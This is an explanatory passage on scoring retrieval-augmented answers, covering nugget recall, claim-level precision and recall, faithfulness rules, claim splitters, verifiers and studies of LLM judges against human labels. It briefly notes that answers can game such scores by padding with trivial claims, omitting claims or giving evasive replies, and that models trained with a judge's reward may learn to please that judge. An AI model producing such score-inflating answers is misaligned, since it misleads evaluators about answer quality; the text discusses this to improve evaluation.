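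Even in that last arrangement, the automatic scores were too high. When assessors and GPT-4.1 matched the same edited nuggets to 20 runs, GPT-4.1 gave every run a higher score, averaging 0.34 compared with the assessors' 0.25. The order of the runs hardly changed, with only 14 of the 190 possible pairs swapping places. A team could therefore have relied on the automatic scores to choose between two systems in most cases, but would have overestimated how complete its answers were by more than a third on average.

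The error went the other way a year earlier. On the 2024 track's edited nuggets, GPT-4o gave full support to 27.2% of the nuggets and the assessors to 35.6%. GPT-4o chose "partial support", which counts as zero in the main score, much more often than the assessors did. Both the grading model and the type of question changed between the two years, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. A correction worked out for one grader and one set of questions may make the scores less accurate for another.

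The 2025 track also reports a looser measure of completeness. Language models draft a list of subtopics for each request, and people review it and edit it where necessary. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. The run with the highest human scores covered 70% of subtopics but contained only 39% of the vital nuggets.

### Claim-level precision and recall

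Often an evaluator has no list of nuggets, only one long reference answer. A grader can then split both the reference and the model's answer into claims, which is a difficult step in itself, and check each side against the other:

- Claim precision = claims in the answer that the reference supports ÷ claims in the answer
- Claim recall = claims in the reference that the answer supports ÷ claims in the reference

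The harmonic mean of the two is the claim-level F1. The evaluation package RAGAS offers this calculation under the name "factual correctness".

Suppose the reference says that a clinic opens at 8:00 on weekdays, is closed on Sundays and sees patients without appointments before noon. A model answers that the clinic opens at 8:00 on weekdays, is closed on Sundays, has step-free access and offers free parking. The reference supports two of the answer's four claims, so precision is 0.50. The answer covers two of the reference's three claims, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Recall here measures completeness, as a nugget score does. The claims about step-free access and parking lower precision even if they are true. Valjakka and colleagues criticised this strict rule in tests of factual correctness.

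Checking claims fixes the worst problem with word overlap. In the earlier lease example, an answer that said 60 days' notice instead of 30 shared nearly all its words with the lease. But the claim "tenants must give 60 days' notice" has no support in a reference that says 30.

### A test with planted errors

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether graders notice when an answer gets gradually worse. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length reference answers from Natural Questions. A language model paraphrased each reference and then, over four rounds, replaced facts with plausible but wrong ones. The errors accumulated from round to round, giving each question five versions of its answer, from fully accurate to mostly false.

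For the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?", the first altered version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changes the year to 1781. The third turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event", and the last replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

To check the altered answers, two evaluators compared 80 of them with versions that a human expert had written for the same level of error, without knowing which was which. They had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of cases. (Their individual choices agreed little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11, which is what one would expect if the two kinds were hard to tell apart.)

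The researchers then scored all 500 answers in two ways. Single-prompt judges received the question, the reference and the answer, and generated feedback and a score from 1 to 5. Claim-based pipelines split the texts into claims and calculated a score from the verdicts on those claims. A good grader's scores should fall as errors increase, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1.

| Method | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
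|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Single-prompt judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Single-prompt judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Single-prompt judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Single-prompt judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Single-prompt judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
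| Claims, separate entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims, separate entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

All the claim-based pipelines did better than all the single-prompt judges. The RAGAS score fell from about 1 for the accurate paraphrase to about 0.2 for the worst version, in which about 20% of the facts were intact.

Llama 3.3 70B appears in both roles, so comparing its two scores is fairer than comparing different models. It reached −0.83 in the pipeline and −0.74 as a judge. But the pipeline used Llama only to split the text, and the verdicts came from a smaller model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The improvement could therefore come from working claim by claim, from the specialised model or from both.

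The design also favours the pipelines somewhat. The researchers spread the changes roughly evenly over the four rounds, so the share of correct claims should fall in roughly equal steps, and Pearson correlation is highest when scores do that. The steps in the judges' rubric aren't equal. It gives a 3 to a mostly correct answer with some inaccuracies and a 2 to one with multiple inaccuracies. Kendall's τ is fairer to the judges because it depends only on order. It narrows the gap for Llama (−0.94 to −0.86) but doesn't close it.

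Another limitation is that many of the altered answers still get the main point right. In the independence example, only the last version names the wrong country. In the example about tied votes in the US Senate, even the worst version says that the Vice President may break the tie, although it gets the legal details wrong. The test therefore measures how well graders track errors of detail in a long answer, and its results may not apply to judging whether the main point is right.

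All six judges were small or older open models, and although the paper appeared in September 2026, its experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper. The results therefore can't show whether a current frontier model with a single prompt would still perform worse than a claim-based pipeline.

### Correlation and agreement

A grader's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if every score is wrong, but kappa can detect this. Suppose a person gives four answers 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a grader gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The correlation is 1, but kappa is −0.33 because the two never agree. The grader would rank systems well but score them much too low. GPT-4.1 made the opposite error in the 2025 TREC results, where it kept the order of the runs but scored them higher than people did.

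In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) based a test on this difference and applied it to 54 models. They used 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, including technical support questions and questions on corporate documents. Three trained annotators compared each answer with its reference and gave 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. Each model graded every answer twice, with the order of the reference and the answer swapped, and the researchers averaged the two grades.

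A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 models did. The second step measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.801 between the annotators. The researchers put each model in a group with the three annotators and calculated how many standard deviations the model's average kappa was from the people's. Of the 36 models, 23 were within one standard deviation and 4 were more than one above. The other 9 failed because they agreed with people too little.

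GPT-4o was one of these, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728. To explain why both steps are necessary, Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Among the real models that passed the first step, the lowest kappa was 0.709, and the models with the highest correlations generally had the highest kappas too. Checking agreement is still worthwhile because it requires nothing extra once the human labels exist, but it affected the results in this dataset less than the example suggests.

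The number of models that pass also depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations instead of 1, 33 models would have passed, including GPT-4o. The standard deviation is uncertain because it was estimated from only three annotators.

A model's size and newness did not reliably predict whether it passed. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, was closest to the human average, while GPT-5's chat version failed with a kappa of 0.720. The four models above the human range agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may be more reliable than any single person, or that they may miss subtleties over which careful people reasonably disagree. Agreement figures alone cannot settle which is true, because they measure how closely a grader's judgments match people's, not how often the grader is right.

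## How is faithfulness scored claim by claim?

Scoring faithfulness works much like checking an answer against a reference answer, except that the evidence is the passages the model received. The scorer splits the answer into claims and judges each one against those passages. This shows which claims lack support, as well as how many.

### The procedure

Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller and an assistant receives the drug's leaflet as context. (The drug is invented.) The assistant replies: "These tablets relieve back pain. The adult dose is 400 mg every eight hours. They work best with food, can cause drowsiness and are unsafe with alcohol." The leaflet supports everything except the dose, which it gives as 200 mg. A scorer would take five steps:

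1. Split the answer into claims. This one has five: the purpose, the dose, the point about food, the side effect and the warning about alcohol.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. "They can cause drowsiness" becomes "The tablets can cause drowsiness", with the drug's name if the answer gives it.
3. Find the relevant evidence. The scorer can use a short leaflet whole, but in a long set of documents it has to search for the passages that bear on each claim.
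4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

*FActScore* (2023) established this approach for long texts, and researchers have mostly used it to check biographies against Wikipedia. In the same year Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, applied it to retrieved passages and gave the formula that many RAG evaluations still use:

Faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

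The painkiller answer scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The original RAGAS prompt for splitting contained only an instruction to create one or more statements from each sentence. Later systems added instructions for step 2.

Mistakes in step 3 can spoil a comparison. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared ordinary RAG with answers from a wiki that a language model had compiled. The first round of scoring cut off the passages for 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims but for none of the 241 cited wiki claims. The verifier couldn't find support in the text that was cut, so the study had to rescore the claims with the full passages.

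Claims are also easier to judge consistently than sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two models graded the same text against Wikipedia. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78–0.84 for claims and 0.63–0.70 for sentences, which often mix right and wrong statements. The size of the unit also changes the score. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences, mainly because one incorrect claim makes the whole sentence count as incorrect.

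### Two kinds of verifier

One kind of verifier is an entailment model, which developers train on pairs of texts labelled for whether the first supports the second. It usually returns a probability, and a cut-off turns this into a verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) used an entailment model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, partly because it takes little compute to run.

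An entailment model may do badly on text unlike its training data. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, trained a small entailment model to check a splitter's output. It was 99% accurate on test data made the same way as its training data, but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a general entailment test on which four off-the-shelf models scored between 81% and 94%.

The alternative is to prompt a general language model. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) defines three labels. A claim is "supported" if the context entails it with the same entity, relation, value, polarity (affirmed or denied) and time. It is "contradicted" if the context supports an incompatible value or a negation. Otherwise, the label is "not enough information". The 400 mg dose has the right entity but the wrong value, so it is contradicted. The verifier must also quote its evidence, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

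Prompted verifiers are easy to adapt but less repeatable. In the wiki study, rerunning the original requests to Claude Opus 4.7 changed between 10% and 14% of the verdicts and moved the overall rates by up to four percentage points. A difference of two or three points between systems could therefore be noise.

The verifier's inputs also determine what the score measures. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the verifier receives both the reference answer and the retrieved evidence. A claim could then pass because the reference supports it, even if no passage does, which mixes correctness with faithfulness. The same paper uses these verdicts to set a cut-off for another score that needs no verifier. This score multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and keeps the highest product. However, similarity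 is a weak substitute for support, since "400 mg every eight hours" closely resembles "200 mg every eight hours".

### Combining the verdicts

The mean gives the painkiller answer 0.8, although a patient who follows it would take double the proper dose. Under the minimum rule, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so it scores 0. A third option is to weight claims by severity:

Weighted score = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

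If the dose claim has a weight of 10 and the other four claims have a weight of 1 each, the answer scores 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29.

The answer could contain fifteen more claims that the leaflet supports but nobody needs, such as "the medicine comes in tablets", and the dose would still be wrong.

| Rule | Five claims | Twenty claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted: dose 10, all others 1 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
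| Weighted: dose 10, trivial claims 0.1, others 1 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Padding an answer with trivial claims raises the mean score to a level most readers would consider excellent. It also raises the weighted score unless the trivial claims have weights near zero.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, sets out the assumptions behind the mean: every claim is equally important, nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and the source does not contradict itself. The painkiller answer breaks the assumption of equal importance. Weighting the claims would fix that, but someone has to choose the weights, ideally before seeing any answers, and a model that assigns them can make mistakes. The TREC assessors' division of facts into "vital" and "okay" is a simple form of weighting.

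The minimum rule is a natural choice for doses, but it penalizes long answers heavily. The answers that Bouchard and colleagues studied had about 25 claims each. Suppose every claim in such an answer is supported, but the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently. The chance that all 25 pass is 0.98²⁵, or 0.60, so the rule would fail 40% of these answers. The same answers would average 0.98 if scored by the mean. The minimum rule also gives an answer with one bad claim the same score as an answer with ten.

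Some researchers use a rule between the two. Magomere and colleagues require every claim to pass when they judge a sentence or a short passage. For long responses, they take the harmonic mean of the verifier's probabilities, which drops sharply if one value is low, and accept the response if the mean is above 0.5. If the verifier gave the four good painkiller claims 0.95 each and the dose claim 0.05, the mean would be 0.21 and the answer would fail. Adding the fifteen trivial claims at 0.95 each would raise the mean to exactly 0.50, and one more such claim would make the answer pass.

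Bouchard and colleagues compared these rules on a related task, combining a model's confidence in each claim into a score for the whole answer, without supplied documents. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the combined score's correlation with the answers' factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This comparison favors the mean because they defined an answer's accuracy as the mean of its claim labels. They still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where catching every unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

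For most evaluations, it makes sense to report both the mean score and the share of answers that contain any unsupported claim. *EvoTrustRAG* reports the second kind of figure. For the painkiller assistant, that figure would include answers with wrong doses, which a reader would miss from a mean of 0.95 alone.

### What goes wrong in splitting

Both the mean and the minimum depend on how the splitter divides the answer. Magomere and colleagues list five properties of a good split. Each claim should be the right size for the verifier, be checkable, follow from the original sentence and make sense on its own. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in that sentence.

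They tested several splitters by checking the resulting claims against Wikipedia or search results. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitter | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The FActScore prompt produced many overlapping or trivial claims, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which inflate the mean as the fifteen extra painkiller claims do. DyDecomp left claims so coarse that errors went unnoticed among true statements. On long responses from Microsoft Copilot, it recognised 94% of supported claims but only 8% of unsupported ones. DyDecomp also used a different verifier, so the size of its claims may not explain the whole gap.

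A lost qualifier can change a claim's meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. RefChecker, which splits text into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, produces "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim. A source that includes the overseas departments would seem to contradict that claim, although the original sentence was right.

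VeriScore, another splitter, keeps the second sentence as one claim. This preserves the meaning, but if only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails and the text scores 1 ÷ 2. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the population claim as separate qualifiers and counts each as a unit, so the same error gives 3 ÷ 4. On 157 biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores were closer to the human ones when qualifiers were scored separately than when each claim was scored as a whole. This held for all five models tested, and the average error fell from 0.09–0.10 to about 0.08.

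Pronouns cause a similar problem. If a splitter leaves "They can cause drowsiness" unchanged, the verifier may match "they" to a different drug in the context. A splitter can also add details that are not in the answer. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger measured both faults on 200 long GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Two models judged every claim, and each table cell gives both results.

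| Splitter | Number of claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Claims that make sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% / 90.6% | 91.3% / 92.4% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% / 98.1% | 95.4% / 94.2% |

VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand on their own, but VeriScore sometimes added context that the answer did not contain. RefChecker produced about half as many claims as the others from the same answers, so its faithfulness scores would have a smaller denominator.

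Bouchard and colleagues found that splitting answers into claims was highly reliable. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one (99.8%) were true to the answer, 13 needed surrounding text to make sense, and only 3 claims were missing. The splitters in the *TriQua* study also did well on biographies, with over 99% of claims following from the text. Splitting plain encyclopaedic facts seems nearly solved, but abstract or heavily qualified prose still causes errors.

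Even a rare splitting error can matter if it accidentally corrects the answer. In an example from Huang, a model gives a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the true date into the claim, the verifier passes it and the model's error doesn't lower the score. Huang therefore checks that the original text supports each claim, that the claims together cover the text, and that they do not repeat one another. A splitter that returned the text unchanged would pass the checks for support and coverage but score zero for variety.

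For short texts, it may be better not to split. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared splitting with direct checking on single claims for which the evidence was already available. With the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, the direct check had an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. TriQua wrongly rejected more supported claims than the direct check did, because it rejected a whole claim if any part failed.

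A splitter also has to select which statements need support. The TriQua prompt leaves out opinions, predictions, advice, remarks such as "Here is the summary" and statements about what the model could not find. This is sensible for an encyclopaedia article but risky for the painkiller answer. If the assistant had written "Take 400 mg every eight hours", this rule might discard the dose as advice, and the answer would then score 1. Evaluations of medical or legal assistants should treat instructions as claims.

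### Several passages, conflicting passages and missing answers

Some claims are supported only by several passages together. Suppose the leaflet names the painkiller's active ingredient, and a hospital guideline warns people with kidney disease against that ingredient. Only together do they support "people with kidney disease should avoid these tablets", so a verifier that checks one passage at a time would reject the claim. In *EvoTrustRAG*, the verifier receives all the retrieved context. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* keeps the passages from every round of search as evidence, although its similarity score still compares a claim with one passage at a time. The instructions should also specify how much inference to allow, such as whether "200 mg every eight hours" supports "600 mg a day".

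Checking a claim against a source assumes that the source is consistent, which is false when its passages conflict. If an old leaflet gives 400 mg and a new one gives 200 mg, the claim "the dose is 400 mg" fits two of the *EvoTrustRAG* definitions, because the context both entails it and supports an incompatible value. Different verifiers, or the same one on different runs, may choose different labels. A separate label for conflicting evidence would identify these cases. An answer could also stay faithful by attributing each figure to its leaflet, and a careful splitter would keep that attribution in the claim.

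A good system declines to answer when the context lacks the answer, but this may leave no claims to score, making the RAGAS formula 0 ÷ 0. *FActScore* averages only over the questions that a model answers, so declining hard questions can raise its score. *EvoTrustRAG* removes statements saying that the evidence is insufficient, unless they assert a fact, and counts a question against the system only if the answer contains at least one bad claim. Each of these scores should appear alongside the share of questions the system declined.

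Removing refusals also hides false ones. "The leaflet does not give a dose" is a statement about the context that a verifier could easily check. If the leaflet does give a dose, the statement is false and the patient goes without information that was available. Checking such statements separately would be better than dropping them.

A lenient scorer makes missing answers hard to notice. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, faithfulness hardly differed between search methods. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence. The prompt may be the reason, but high scores from a tool that penalises only contradictions are weak evidence that it worked.

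### Does training for faithfulness reduce accuracy?

A model that learns to stay within its documents might answer fewer questions correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), using questions that require combining several documents. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions. In the full set-up, the model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons step by step and then answers. The reward depends on whether the format, documents and answer are right, and on how faithful a larger model judges the response to be. The larger model checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, leads to the answer and makes claims that the cited documents support.

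The table gives results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of answers that exactly matched a reference, then the share of responses that the judge found faithful overall.

| Test set | Before training | Trained without the faithfulness reward | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% / 58.5% | 51.5% / 82.0% | 53.1% / 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 56.5% / 83.3% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 64.1% / 96.3% |
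| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% / 76.9% | 76.5% / 94.7% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

Training raised both accuracy and faithfulness, but most of the improvement came without the faithfulness reward. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of that reward, which added an average of 1.75 points of accuracy and 1.89 points of faithfulness across four response formats and the three test sets. Both measures rose in every comparison. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not benefit, and its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 6.0% to 1.4%.

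The same judge supplied the training reward and the final faithfulness scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well with that judge. Two annotators reviewed 500 responses and agreed with the judge's four separate checks 93% of the time on average, but the published score is a separate overall verdict. That score also depends on how much there is to check. Before training, the 7B model scored 58.5% on MuSiQue when it used the full format, but 76.5% when it wrote only its reasoning and answer.

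A more basic limitation is that the documents in these tests contain the evidence for the right answer, mixed with irrelevant material, so following them rarely conflicts with answering correctly. The tests don't cover sources with errors, like the clinic page that lists the wrong opening time, where a more faithful model would answer incorrectly more often.

### Why a perfect score can go with a bad answer

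Errors in the documents carry over into a claim-by-claim score, which also depends on whether the search found the right documents. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about telecommunications documents in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Qwen3.5 9B was the most faithful, at 0.859, but scored only 0.303 for factual correctness, measured as claim-level F1 against reference answers. Qwen3 8B scored lower for faithfulness (0.780) but higher for factual correctness (0.380).

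The search system is a likely cause. The three passages it supplied included the right one for only 28.5% of the questions, although at least one came from the right file 70% of the time. A model can report an irrelevant passage accurately and still not answer the question. The strict F1 measure probably lowered the correctness scores too, since it penalises true details that the reference omits.

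Leaving out a claim can also raise an answer's faithfulness score. Deleting the dose from the painkiller answer raises its mean from 0.8 to 1 and also satisfies the minimum rule, even if the dose was what the patient wanted to know. *FActScore* acknowledges that its score measures precision without recall, so a model can raise it by giving fewer facts. SAFE, a later system, also measures recall against a target number of facts. But the target does not specify which facts the answer needs, so four harmless statements about the tablets could meet a target of four without mentioning the dose.

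## How well do automated judges detect unsupported answers?

Every faithfulness score depends on a judge model detecting statements that the documents do not support. Researchers test judges by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. Judges miss many unsupported answers in these tests, although some of their apparent mistakes are errors in the labels.

### One verdict for the whole answer

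FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that tests how models write long answers based on a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only that document.

Version 2, from December 2025, keeps the prompts but replaces the judges. Cheng and colleagues describe how it scores an answer:

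1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the whole answer is grounded. They apply the minimum rule, so one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer.
2. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of answers it passes, and the benchmark averages the two scores.
3. The same two judges check whether each answer addresses the request. An answer that does not counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word of it.

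Using judges from two companies limits the effect of a judge favouring its own model's answers.

The third step is necessary because a model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports this reply, but the reply gives no specific reason. Without disqualification, it would score higher than a detailed answer with one wrong figure.

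In version 1, disqualification lowered models' scores by 1–5% and changed which model came first. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

The check probably missed most evasive answers, however. Version 1 used three judges and disqualified an answer only if all three agreed. Jacovi and colleagues tested these judges on 450 human-labelled answers. Going by the error rates they reported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. (This assumes that "positive" in their table means evasive. If it meant the opposite, the judges would have rejected most of the good answers, which doesn't fit the small drop in scores.) Because all three had to agree, together they would have caught at most the 19% that GPT-4o caught.

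### The test on 320 answers

To choose the judges for version 2, Cheng and colleagues compared several models with human ratings of 320 answers. They published each judge's precision and recall, which are enough to calculate how many grounded and ungrounded answers it passed. About 79% of the answers were grounded, and 252 is the only count near that share for which the recall figures give whole numbers of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall was 83.33%, so it passed 210 of the 252. Those 210 made up 85.71% of all the answers it passed (its precision), so it passed 245 in total, including 35 ungrounded ones. The same steps give 183 and 22 for GPT-5.

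The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it fails).

| Judge | Passed, of 252 grounded | Passed, of 68 ungrounded | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Passing every answer unread | 252 | 68 | 78.75% | 50.0% |

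Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 passed about a third. There were only 68 ungrounded answers, so these shares could be off by more than ten percentage points, but neither judge was close to reliable.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the answers were grounded. Marking every answer as grounded would have been more accurate than using either of the two judges that Cheng and colleagues chose. The most accurate judge in the whole test, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older prompt (80.9%), marked 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers as grounded. Cheng and colleagues instead chose their judges by macro-F1. Both scored about 65 out of 100, compared with 44 for marking every answer as grounded.

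The prompt affected the results as much as the model did. GPT-5 passed 49 ungrounded answers with the older prompt and 22 with the new one, but it also rejected 51 more grounded answers with the new prompt. The effect was even larger in the tests for version 1. GPT-4o passed 94% of ungrounded answers when the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, and 32% when the prompt required it to label every sentence and quote the evidence for each supported one. With that second prompt, GPT-4o also wrongly failed 17% of grounded answers, up from 1%.

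Despite its errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the overall pass rate nearly right. It passed 245 of the 320 answers, or 76.6%, and the true share was 78.75%. It wrongly failed 42 answers and wrongly passed 35, so the errors almost cancelled out. Its verdicts are good enough for estimating how often a system is faithful but not for finding its bad answers. A person who reviewed only the 75 answers that Gemini failed would find that 42 were fine, and would miss the 35 bad ones it passed.

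Gemini's errors cancel only when the mix of faithful and unfaithful answers is close to the one in this test. With the same error rates, Gemini would pass 83% of the answers from a perfectly faithful model and 51% of the answers from a model that was never faithful. A ten-point difference in faithfulness between two models would shrink to about three points in Gemini's scores. GPT-5's errors did not cancel even in this test, where it passed only 64.1% of the answers. The benchmark reports the average of the two judges, which would have been 70.3%, more than eight points too low.

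The judges' error rates also differ between the models that write the answers. If they were constant, the two judges would pass an average of 42% of answers even from a model that was never faithful. But o3 scored 36.2% on the leaderboard and o4 mini 29.3%. The judges must have caught a larger share of these two models' errors than they did in the test, or disqualified many of their answers as evasive. Corrections to a pass rate should therefore use judge error rates measured on answers from the system under evaluation.

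### Showing the judge other models' errors

Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they add unsupported information when summarising short articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at the time. A small trained model called HHEM checked each summary, which made it practical to compare more than 130 language models. Replies of five words or fewer counted as refusals, so the evasive answer about revenue would not count as one.

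Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared HHEM and other detectors with human labels on four sets of summaries. No method reached an average balanced accuracy of 78%. Splitting each summary into claims first raised the average of some small trained detectors, such as one version of MiniCheck (from 62.5% to 68.8%), but GPT-4o did better when it judged the whole summary (77.4% with its best prompt, compared with 73.0% for claims). The prompts also differed, so splitting may not explain all of GPT-4o's gap.

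The detectors did worst on FaithBench, which contains 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. Its creators chose articles on which automated detectors often disagreed, so it is harder than ordinary text, especially for the detectors that they used to choose the articles. Human annotators marked the problems in each summary and sorted them into three types:

- Unwanted: the article contradicts the statement or does not support it
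- Benign: the article does not contain the statement, but general knowledge supports it
- Questionable: the annotators could not clearly classify the statement

FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, gives the judge model the other nine summaries of the same article, with human annotations, before it judges a summary. The annotations mark the wrong words, the part of the article they relate to and the type of problem. The table compares each model's balanced accuracy on FaithBench with these annotated summaries to its best result without them.

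| Judge | Without annotated summaries | With them |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Every model except the small Llama improved considerably. With the annotations, o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted statements and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones. With more annotated examples, it caught more of the bad summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more of the clean ones.

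These figures leave out the 151 summaries that annotators labelled benign or questionable. A benign addition is true but unfaithful, like the correct opening time that was missing from the clinic's page, and o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign. When Tamber and colleagues counted both groups as unfaithful, on a slightly smaller set of articles, o3-mini's balanced accuracy was 65.2% without the annotations and 77.6% with them. The annotations helped less on question answering from supplied passages, raising balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%.

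FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking than Vectara's existing leaderboard was. FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 possible pairs of models differently from the human annotations, compared with 16 for the leaderboard. The comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge because FaithJudge scored the same summaries as the annotators, while the leaderboard covered many other articles.

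The method needs people to annotate several answers about each document before the judge can assess a new answer about it. This is practical for a benchmark that reuses the same documents for years, but not for an operator whose users ask about new documents every day.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges still make many errors on varied text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of several such judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets with 29,320 test claims. For each claim, a judge decides whether a single document supports it. Two judges were commercial "decision models", which return a probability instead of text, and another was a general-purpose frontier model. The GauntletScore system, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines all three. It splits claims into parts and counts evidence against a claim only if two of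 the models agree.

The table gives results for a sample of 2,992 claims. Hobbs and Hinson do not name the three models.

| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

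The balanced accuracies are too close to show whether the frontier model or GauntletScore is better, but the judges raise false alarms and miss unsupported claims at different rates. If a system produced 1,000 claims and 900 were supported, decision model A would raise about 95 false alarms and miss 32 unsupported claims at these rates. The frontier model would raise about 183 false alarms and miss 21. A hospital might accept 88 more false alarms to catch 11 or 12 more unsupported claims, but a team with little time for review might not.

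Scores depend much more on the kind of text being checked than on which leading judge is used. The five best judges on the public leaderboard averaged between 78.5% and 79.5%, but each scored about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, and about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps of reasoning.

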